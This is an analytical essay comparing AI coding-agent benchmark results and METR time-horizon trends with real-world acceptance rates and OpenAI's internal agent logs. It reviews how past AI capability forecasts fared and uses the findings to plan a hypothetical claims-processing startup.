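Most coding benchmarks count an agent's code as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the program, also want code that others can read and extend, that follows the project's conventions and that doesn't break anything the tests miss.

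METR (2025) first looked at this difference on a small scale, using 18 real tasks from two open-source projects similar to those in the first trial. The tasks had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them, and its code passed the original author's tests in 38 percent of attempts. METR's staff read that code and judged none of it ready to use as it stood.

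A larger study followed in March 2026. METR paid four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes that five models had written for 95 tasks. The models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They reviewed only changes that had passed the automatic tests, and METR assumed that they would have rejected the others. METR checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found one on which the tests had rejected a good solution.

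Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, and METR therefore treats that rate as a full score. If they accept 34 percent of a model's changes, the model's adjusted score is 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects. Without the adjustment, it was 35 points.

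The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes shifted as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but reviewers more often found that its passing code did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the acceptance rate, although many of its failures were now only about style and quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models on quality.

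The study is much less conclusive on whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. When METR kept only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For one of the projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. METR calls the evidence for a growing gap weak, which seems right.

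METR also warns against reading its result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would get comments from the reviewer and try again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The tasks were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study, so the gap might be wider on larger tasks.

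In a product, however, a second attempt after a reviewer's comments still takes the reviewer's time. Somebody has to read all the code that passes the tests to find the half that must go back to the agent or to a person. A claims company could make the same mistake as the benchmark if it checked only that its agent's decision letter quoted the right clause, because an experienced handler might still refuse to sign the letter.

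### OpenAI's record of its own researchers

OpenAI can see what its researchers ask coding agents to do, and published two reports on this in 2026, both titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The second came out on 18 November. It sorts tasks by how long they would probably take a person and gives the share that agents finished with no human help, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported:

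| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code OpenAI uses to run finished models for its users. One technology site, summarizing Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half…* (2026), wrote that the agents failed 75 percent of these coding tasks. That overstates the failures, because the 75 percent includes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in.

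OpenAI's agents did far worse at this code than at deciding that a training run had gone wrong, even though code is easier to check automatically. These differences therefore don't depend simply on whether a program can check the work or it needs judgment. A builder cannot assume that an agent will do a job well just because the job resembles a benchmark.

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge how each task had turned out and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. It estimated how long each task would take a person rather than timing anyone. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. (Fortune reported the four to eight hours as the agents' time, but they are the estimated time for a person.) OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports do not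 form a single series.

The classifier could easily overcount successes. Maintainers in METR's study rejected half of the code that had passed automatic tests, and a classifier that looks for signs of success in a record may miss similar faults. Leaving out uncertain cases may also inflate the success rate, if researchers tend to drop bad results without comment. But these researchers were using the results for their own work, so they had good reason to complain when an agent got something wrong.

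The rise from 23 to 46 percent is harder to interpret than the level, because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed between March and October. Suppose a quarter of the tasks in March were monitoring and the rest were coding for finished models, with the success rates of 79 and 25 percent given above, for an overall rate of 38.5 percent. If monitoring then grew to half of all tasks, the overall rate would rise to 52 percent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report does name monitoring as one of the categories that had grown most since January.

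The bias could also go the other way, because people who come to trust an agent may give it harder work. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one request equivalent to more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's time bands correct for length, but two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. If researchers were handing over harder three-hour tasks in October than in March, the agents improved by more than the figures show. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which bias was larger. Still, a change in the mix of tasks seems unlikely to explain by itself a doubling in seven months, with an even larger relative rise for the longer tasks.

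The researchers value these agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at OpenAI's public prices, and that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But the first METR trial showed that skilled people can be very wrong about their own gains, and OpenAI's staff do not pay the $2,400. In interviews, the staff also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

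Even a high success rate on delegated tasks may speed up a whole project only a little. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of AI hype, points to software companies where AI writes almost all of the code. He says these companies release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. In his view, people still do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. If a claims handler spends five of eight hours reading and drafting and three on the telephone, an agent that takes over all the reading and drafting makes the handler at most 2.7 times as fast. In its September report, OpenAI similarly expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

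### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam uses these figures to sharply criticize METR's chart. He compares the length of task that agents can complete at an 80 percent success rate in real work at OpenAI and Google to the length expected from the benchmark trend. By his estimate, the expected length is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Using the forecasts in AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI progress accelerates very fast, the ratios are 111 and 114. He adds that the gap is growing, because the task length for OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

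Naam also compared his estimates with the best model available on 1 September, whose benchmark horizon he puts at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times that for Google, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. He is therefore claiming that the agents manage about ten minutes of work with 80 percent success, when they would manage roughly six or seven hours if the benchmarks were a good guide (33 times 12 minutes and 41 times 9 minutes).

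METR's own equation also gives an 80 percent horizon close to ten minutes, even though the agents complete 46 percent of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour band. The middles of OpenAI's two bands can be taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In October the odds of success were 0.85 on the shorter tasks and 0.54 on the longer ones. A logistic curve through both points has a slope of 0.66, crosses 50 percent at 2.2 hours and reaches 80 percent at 16 minutes. The March figures give a slope of 1, a 50 percent horizon of 51 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 13 minutes.

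On this reading, Naam is right about the level and the trend. The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter, as it would if agents were learning to do long tasks but still failing at a fair number of short ones for reasons unrelated to length.

However, both 80 percent figures lie far outside the range of the data, since the shortest band starts at two hours, and small changes in the data shift them a lot. If agents had finished 30 percent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35, the curve would have been steeper and the 80 percent horizon would have more than doubled, to 36 minutes. Naam worked with more detailed data than the two bands, so his estimate may be less sensitive, but anyone who quotes it should give a range.

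### Replies to Naam

Naam's critics object first that his benchmark horizons are reconstructions. METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models for much of 2026, so he relies on estimates that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. Forecasters can work out the conversion from older models that have both a score and a horizon. The index is a sensible basis, but small errors in it become large errors in the horizon. A year of recent progress added about 14 points to the index and made the horizon about ten times longer. If those two changes correspond, an error of five points in the index changes the horizon by a factor of 2.3.

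The conversion would have to be wrong by about 21 points, or a year and a half of progress, to account for a 33-fold gap. METR's November measurements also make an error that large unlikely. METR put the horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. If this is the 50 percent horizon and the slope is 1, the 80 percent horizon would be about ten hours, close to the six or seven hours that Naam's ratios imply. The figure of 26.7 hours for the best model in September looks too high by comparison, so the ratios of 133 and 177 deserve less weight than those of 33 and 41.

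The second reply, that some tasks researchers delegate are impossible, is much more damaging. METR's tasks have known solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to use a method that cannot work. If one task in five is impossible, no agent can succeed at more than 80 percent of them. The following table shows what the same OpenAI figures imply about the possible tasks, assuming the share of impossible ones was the same in March and October.

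| Assumption | 50% horizon, March and October | 80% horizon, March and October | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks are possible | 51 minutes, 2.2 hours | 13 minutes, 16 minutes | 19 months |
| One task in five is impossible | 1.2 hours, 4.1 hours | 19 minutes, 44 minutes | 6 months |

This change removes the slow growth at 80 percent success and narrows the gap in level from about 33-fold to about tenfold. The table doesn't refute Naam, because nobody has published the true share of impossible tasks, but it shows that his claim about a growing gap depends on that unknown share.

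This reply helps METR more than it helps a builder. Customers also send claims that no one can decide, because the policy is missing or two documents contradict each other, and a claims company can't leave these out of its success rate. But it can check whether the agent recognises them and passes them to a person. A failure to do that is much easier to fix than an inability to do the work.

A difference in units may account for more of the gap. METR measures a task by how long it takes professionals who are new to the project. OpenAI's estimates may refer to researchers who know the project well, although its September report describes the estimates only as the time a human would take. A job that takes an insider two hours could easily take a newcomer six, which would make METR's horizons look three times as long for the same difficulty. They would then overstate what agents can do compared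 with an experienced employee, which is the comparison most employers care about.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's data. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. As the Rundown AI points out, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude produced some of the ratings. OpenAI counts tasks that agents finish with no help, so comparing the two companies' figures can't settle which is ahead. METR had better access, but its report is heavily redacted, so the public cannot check whether Anthropic is far ahead. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible.

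OpenAI and Google probably differ from most builders in the other direction, because their researchers get the newest models early, know how to instruct them and can use them almost without regard to cost. An insurer's staff, for example, have none of these advantages, though their work may be simpler than frontier research. No one has published comparable logs from an ordinary company.

### Level and slope

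The evidence that agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks is fairly strong, because every comparison shows it. Maintainers accepted about half of the code that passed the tests. In October, OpenAI's agents had a 50 percent horizon of two to four hours, while METR's tasks put it at about a work week, ten to eighteen times as long. A founder who reads that agents can now do a week's work and concludes that they can handle an eight-hour claim file has probably overestimated their horizon by three or four doublings.

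The rate of improvement looks much better for those who want to build early. In OpenAI's logs, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, or every four if a fifth of the tasks were impossible. Both rates are within the range METR has found on its benchmark tasks. The change between METR's two trials also suggests fast improvement. The maintainers' scores may have risen more slowly than the test scores, but they did rise. A constant gap in level only delays a product by a fixed time.

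How quickly task length grows at high success rates is still in dispute, and the answer matters greatly to the claims company. Suppose its files were like OpenAI's research tasks and it needed 80 percent success on eight-hour files. The same two rows of data support two very different forecasts. If task length starts at 44 minutes and doubles every six months, models would reach eight hours in under two years. If it starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 19 months, they would take more than seven years.

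The company can answer the question for its own work much better with its own test than with OpenAI's logs. It should set aside a fixed sample of real files, including the incomplete ones, run every new model on them, and have experienced handlers judge the results. Because the files never change, the results cannot improve merely because staff have learned which claims to give the agent. The handlers should also record how long each check takes. If they need four hours to check an eight-hour file, even an agent that succeeds on 46 percent of files, as OpenAI's did on two-to-four-hour tasks, would save them less time than they spend checking.

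## How past forecasts have fared and how to use a new one

The claims company has two forecasts for its eight-hour files, one of less than two years and one of more than seven, and the same data support both. We can't check a prediction about 2028 yet, but we can check many earlier predictions about language models. Some were about test scores. Others gave a date by which a flaw would disappear or a system would be widely used, and these have mostly been wrong in a different way.

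### Forecasts of test scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by 2025. Google's model Minerva reached 50.3 percent in June 2022, so progress that the forecasters had expected to take about four years took one.

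In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, gave it a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result alone doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, since an event with an 8.6 percent chance happens about one time in twelve. But the institute later found that both groups had also underestimated progress on MATH and other benchmarks, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it by more.

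Forecasters have done better since then, at least over one year. AI Digest, a newsletter, asked 421 people to predict scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared the median (middle) forecast with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
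| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | too high |

The forecasters' written reasons help explain two of the misses. On Cybench, many did not extend the trend and guessed that the problems would stay hard. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that companies optimise for the benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI agrees with those arguments and finds the shortfall slightly puzzling. Few problems may have remained within reach, since all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87 percent of its problems.

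The early forecasts were too low partly because progress sped up. In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Forecasts that extended a trend from before these models existed would have been too low on all three.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

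METR's first trend, published in March 2025, had the time horizon doubling every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month earlier, had a horizon of about one hour, so the trend predicted about seven hours by October 2026. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, or 40 hours, as Faisal reported. That is almost six times the predicted horizon, and the seven-month trend would not have reached it until the spring of 2028.

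The forecast was only slightly too slow at first. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four models released in 2025, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached the predicted lengths only one to three months early. METR had also said from the beginning that the horizon might have doubled every three to five months in 2024. With a four-month doubling time, the same calculation gives 32 hours, close to the measured figure. A founder who planned with only the headline rate would have waited too long, but a range based on both rates would have included the right answer.

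Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who writes for Redwood Research, first overestimated progress and then underestimated it. He thought models could plausibly reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because companies were spending much more on reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 percent. He then expected the horizon to double every 170 days and reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives 15 hours by November 2026, or 23 hours using METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5.

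A reader objected at the time that Greenblatt was inferring too much from one release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap rather than impressive. The objection looks good in hindsight, because the forecast that replaced his overly fast case turned out to be too slow.

Something similar happened to Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called this much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The one-work-week horizon that METR reported in November is at the upper edge of her first range and well below her revised guess.

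An error in hours is hard to compare across forecasts, but an error in doublings converts directly into months of waiting:

| Forecast | Made in | Horizon it implies | Compared with about 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend | March 2025 | 7 hours in October 2026 | 2.5 doublings too low |
| Greenblatt's 170-day trend | August 2025 | 15 to 23 hours in November 2026 | 0.8 to 1.4 too low |
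| Cotra's first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 0.7 too low |
| Cotra's revision | March 2026 | over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | at least 1.3 too high |

The last column is rough. METR changed its task set twice over this period, and its work-week figure rests mostly on estimated human times. Cotra's forecasts run until 31 December, so a model that METR has not yet measured could still narrow her second miss. But errors of this size matter to a company that needs three doublings. The smallest, 0.7 doublings, equals two and a half months of progress at the fastest recent pace and five months at the old one.

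### AI 2027 and its updates

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The project included many numbers so that readers could check the forecast. In February 2026, it graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

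That percentage depends on how they averaged. They grouped the fifteen predictions by category and averaged the groups, because seven were about computing power, which they consider less central. Averaging the fifteen individually gives 75 percent, and the median is 84. The programming forecast did worst among the scores they discuss. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

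The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version one uses. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the forecast's timelines model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory on the originally shared graph, which contained an error. A founder who relied on that graph in 2025 would have expected faster progress than occurred.

The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. One was that agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and that many companies would still find uses for them. The scenario is famous for predicting very fast progress, but it also correctly predicted that these flaws would last through 2025.

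At 65 percent of the predicted speed, the events that AI 2027 placed in 2027 would start in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Its authors also expected slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, put their medians for full automation of coding at 2029 and the early 2030s, respectively.

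In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reversed direction, and their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved their forecasts earlier. They started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up due to AI. From this they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

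Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had assigned less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large by November. They looked for the reason but could not reach strong conclusions. They also say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, although they doubt that any would change the main result. The estimate that influenced them most comes from METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

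Measured by task length, though, AI 2027 is well ahead of reality. Its central trajectory reaches an 80 percent horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon is one work week, its 80 percent horizon is probably around ten hours. Closing that twelvefold gap would take 3.6 doublings, or about a year at METR's latest rate. The scenario is therefore about a year ahead of events in the length of tasks that models complete on tests, though it is five months behind them in how much AI speeds up AI research. Naam finds a much larger gap, 111-fold, when he compares AI 2027 with real work inside OpenAI.

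Both results could be true if AI can speed up research a great deal without doing long tasks reliably, for example because researchers run many agents and discard what fails. An insurer can't use an agent that way, so a founder can't use the November forecast to predict whether agents will reliably complete eight-hour claim files.

The same forecast, if it is right, also undermines the case for an early start. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If that happens, the models the claims company needs would arrive in time, but an insurer could have an AI build the same product from scratch, so the company's eighteen months of preparation would be worth very little.

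### Forecasts of fixed flaws and wide use

In June 2023 Sam Altman said that hallucination would be much less of a problem in a year and a half or two years, and that by then people would no longer be talking about it. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, predicted the same month that hallucination would be largely eliminated by 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI a goal of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026.

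| Who and when | Claim | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2023 | Hallucination much reduced by mid-2025 and no longer discussed | Models were more accurate, but the problem remained a main topic | half right |
| Suleyman, June 2023 | Hallucination largely eliminated by 2025 | In late 2025 almost every model tested by Artificial Analysis was more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly | too optimistic |
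| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | By October, true at Anthropic and some of its customers, according to Amodei, but not of programming in general | too optimistic |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had one | met, by OpenAI's definition |
| AI Digest's forecasters, for the end of 2025 | $16 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $30.4 billion | too low |
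| AI Digest's forecasters, for the end of 2025 | 2% of Americans name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.6% | too high |

Altman's prediction about hallucination was partly right, since models answer far more questions correctly than they did in 2023. But in September 2025, after the two years he had predicted were over, OpenAI researchers published a paper (Kalai and colleagues) on why models still make things up. In late 2026, leading models still guess on between 4 and 59 percent of the questions they can't answer correctly. A business that started in 2023 with a product that needed truthful answers and enough money for two years would have closed before the problem was fixed.

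Amodei's forecast described his own company well, and Boris Cherny's account of writing all his code with Claude Code by November 2025 fits it. But Amodei did not limit the forecast to Anthropic, and most listeners thought he meant programmers everywhere. A founder who relied on that timetable to sell tools to ordinary software companies would have been too early. Nobody knows how early, because there is no reliable count of how much of the world's code AI writes.

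OpenAI's research intern is the only one of these goals that its forecaster declared met on time. OpenAI defines it as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research jobs, some of which would keep a skilled person busy for several days. The longest tasks for which OpenAI has published success rates take four to eight hours, and in October agents finished only 35 percent of those without help. The definition allows for human help, so the claim may still be true. OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

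The record only partly supports the idea that people underestimate future test scores and overestimate progress in fixing flaws. The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were far too low on scores, but more recent ones have missed in both directions, and both AI 2027 and the survey were too high on SWE-bench Verified. The predictions that hallucination would end were too optimistic, but there are only two of them. Forecasts of wide use have had the most mixed results. Amodei expected programmers' work to change sooner than it did, but the survey's forecasters, who were more bullish about AI than almost anyone, expected little more than half the revenue the companies earned.

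With steady progress, a model's scores can exceed forecasts while a flaw lasts longer than forecast. Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly, so that its odds of being right are 1 to 1, and each year of progress multiplies those odds by ten. After one year it answers 91 percent correctly, far more than most forecasters would expect, but about one answer in eleven is still wrong. In the second year the score rises by only 8 points, to 99 percent, and in the third it reaches 99.9 percent. People who watch the score see the problem almost solved after the first year, when a user who needs an error rate of one in a thousand still has two years to wait.

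Wide adoption takes time because a company must change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and benchmarks don't measure any of that. Revenue can still exceed forecasts, because a few customers may spend heavily while most firms are only experimenting. For the claims company, the number of insurers willing to let an agent draft decisions matters more than worldwide spending on models.

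### Interests and selection

Altman, Suleyman and Amodei all ran companies that sold language models when they made these predictions. A customer who believes hallucination will be gone in two years is more willing to sign a contract today. The record could lean optimistic even if all three were honest, because companies seldom promote executives who doubt the product and interviewers seldom quote cautious answers.

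A company that forecasts its own achievement can also choose what counts as success. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI could also direct its staff and computers at the target. Its deadline was therefore partly a plan, and is weak evidence about whether a company with no control over model training, like the insurer's supplier, can predict the next model's abilities.

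The AI Futures Project has no model to sell, but it wants governments and companies to pause or slow frontier development, and short timelines make that case more urgent. It has earned some trust by publicly grading its predictions and by lengthening its timelines in 2025, even though this weakened its argument. The AI Digest survey was also slanted, because its respondents were mostly the newsletter's readers and followers, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Yet Epoch AI found that respondents with shorter timelines predicted the 2025 results about as well as those with longer ones. Strong beliefs about the next decade seem to have little effect on how accurately people forecast the next twelve months.

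Selection bias is harder to correct for. People remember the MATH forecast because it was far too low, and they quote Suleyman because models still hallucinate. Thousands of less striking predictions came roughly true or failed without notice, and nobody collected them. A better test uses forecasters who publish a full list of predictions and later grade every one. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the following edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

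That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if a partial hit counts as half. The forecasters were well informed, chose their own claims, looked one year ahead and graded the results themselves. Many of the claims were probably bold, since there is little reason to publish a prediction that everyone shares, so an ordinary forecast may do better. But if a business plan depends on two independent bold predictions, each as reliable as these, the chance that both come true is about one in four.

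Even a forecast from someone with good judgement and no product to sell can only change a builder's estimate of the odds. Cotra changed her mind after one model's result, which had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Greenblatt changed his after one release. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast by more than a year in under three months. A builder who followed each revision would have slowed down in August 2025 and sped up in March 2026. The builder would have had to bear the consequences of those changes, and the forecasters would not.

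### From a forecast to a date

A forecast of growth becomes a date in two steps. The number of doublings a project needs is

n = log₂(needed horizon ÷ present horizon)

and the wait is n times the doubling time. If the claims company's agent can do one-hour tasks and needs to do eight-hour ones, n is 3. The wait is 11 months at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, and 21 months at the original seven.

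That holds only if the present horizon applies to the company's own work. Naam estimates that agents' horizon on real tasks at OpenAI was 33 times shorter than test results would suggest. Closing that gap takes five more doublings, which adds 18 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower. At 50 percent success the gap looked smaller, between 10 and 18 times, and would add three or four doublings. ErnestScribbler calculated that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would add another 1.2 doublings.

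| Starting assumption | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test horizon applies to claim files | 3 | 11 months | 21 months |
| The test horizon is overstated 2.3 times | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |
| Real work lags tests tenfold | 6.3 | 23 months | 44 months |
| Real work lags tests 33-fold | 8 | 29 months | 56 months |

The company has money for twelve months, so its plan works in one of the eight cells, with a month to spare. The cells are not equally likely, so this does not make the chance of success one in eight. The recent record makes the left-hand column more likely, and the previous section's evidence makes the lower rows more likely. A founder who shows investors only the top left figure has chosen the most favourable value for both unknowns.

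A company that measures the horizon on its own files has already included the gap between tests and real work, and would count it twice if it added the five doublings. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the horizon on tests, and adding a fixed number of months cannot correct for the difference. Nguyen and Fithian also found that equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard steps, so a team should not assume that its next three doublings will take as long as the last three.

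### Planning with a range

An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead a forecast looks. The horizon has doubled about twice as fast as METR's March 2025 trend. Over four months that difference amounts to about half a doubling, which is hardly noticeable in a product, but over twenty months it came to 2.5 doublings. Building for the model expected in two to six months, as some people advise, is therefore much safer than relying on the model expected in eighteen months, even if both plans use the same chart.

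A team with a longer project can use the range to decide what to do first. The claims company can start now on work that is useful at every date in the table, such as agreeing with insurers on access to their records, provided it can afford to keep that work going through a 29-month wait. Hiring a sales team makes sense only in the case shown in the top left cell, so the company should wait until it knows that this case applies. If the plan fails in most of the range, the company can raise more money, choose a task that needs fewer doublings, or set the project aside and keep testing. Drafting summaries of two-hour files, for example, needs one doubling from a one-hour horizon, which at the faster pace shortens the wait from 23 months to 16, even with a tenfold lag.

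A company can also use the AI Futures Project's method, which is to write down a concrete path, compare it with later events and adjust the expected speed. The comparison is possible only if the path includes numbers. If a team's plan expects the necessary model in month 12 and progress runs at 65 percent of the planned pace, as it did for AI 2027 in its first months, the model arrives in month 18 or 19.

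### Testing each model and setting a stopping date

The company needs METR's chart only until it has results of its own. Suppose it keeps a fixed sample of 200 settled claim files. Today's best model handles 30 percent of them correctly, and a new one, four months later, handles 40 percent. The odds of success have gone from 0.43 to 0.67, a rise of 1.56 times. If the odds keep rising by that factor every four months, the company can work out when they will reach any level it needs:

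| Success rate needed | Odds | Months after the 40% result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 80% | 4 | 16 |
| 98% | 49 | 39 |

This forecast is based on the company's own kind of work and standard of correctness, so it doesn't need to be adjusted for the gap between benchmarks and real tasks. It still assumes that growth will continue, and it will be too optimistic if some files are impossible to decide, because the success rate then can't reach 100 percent.

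The estimate is also noisy at first. With 200 files, a measured rate near 40 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Chance could have raised one model's score and lowered the other's, so the true gain could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 20 points. The rate would take decades to reach 80 percent at the low end of that range, and less than a year at the high end. Running each file several times reduces this noise, and testing a third and fourth model reduces it further.

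The company can set its stopping date from the same numbers. Suppose the product needs 80 percent, with claims handlers checking every decision, and the money lasts twelve months. To get from 30 to 80 percent in that time, the success rate has to be about 47 percent in month four and 66 percent in month eight. The company writes these figures down at the start. In month four it measures 40 percent, 7 points short, which could be bad luck. If the odds go on rising at the same rate, it will measure 51 percent in month eight, 15 points short and far outside the margin. At that rate the agent reaches 80 percent around month 20. Month eight is therefore the right time to decide whether to stop, because the company can tell by then whether it is behind, and it still has a third of its money left for a smaller product or an orderly shutdown.

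The team has to choose the date before it sees any results. A better model is always expected within a few months, so a team that asks each time whether to wait for one more release will nearly always find a reason to. People who have worked on a tool are also poor judges of it, as METR's first trial with developers showed. The team has to fix the pass mark in advance too. Otherwise it could decide in month eight that a claim counts as correct even when a handler has to repair the letter, and reach its target without a better agent.

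If the company stops, it can keep the 200 files, the handlers' judgements and the test instructions, and spend a day or two rerunning the test whenever a developer releases a new model. If a model passes the mark set at the start, the company can resume the project.

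## Usage data and surveys: how much early work survives the next model

The claims company's 200 test files survive any change of model, but much of what its engineers build around the model may not. The carry-over assumption holds only if enough of the early work keeps its value. Usage records show how often companies change models, and surveys show what they lose when they do.

### How fast companies change models

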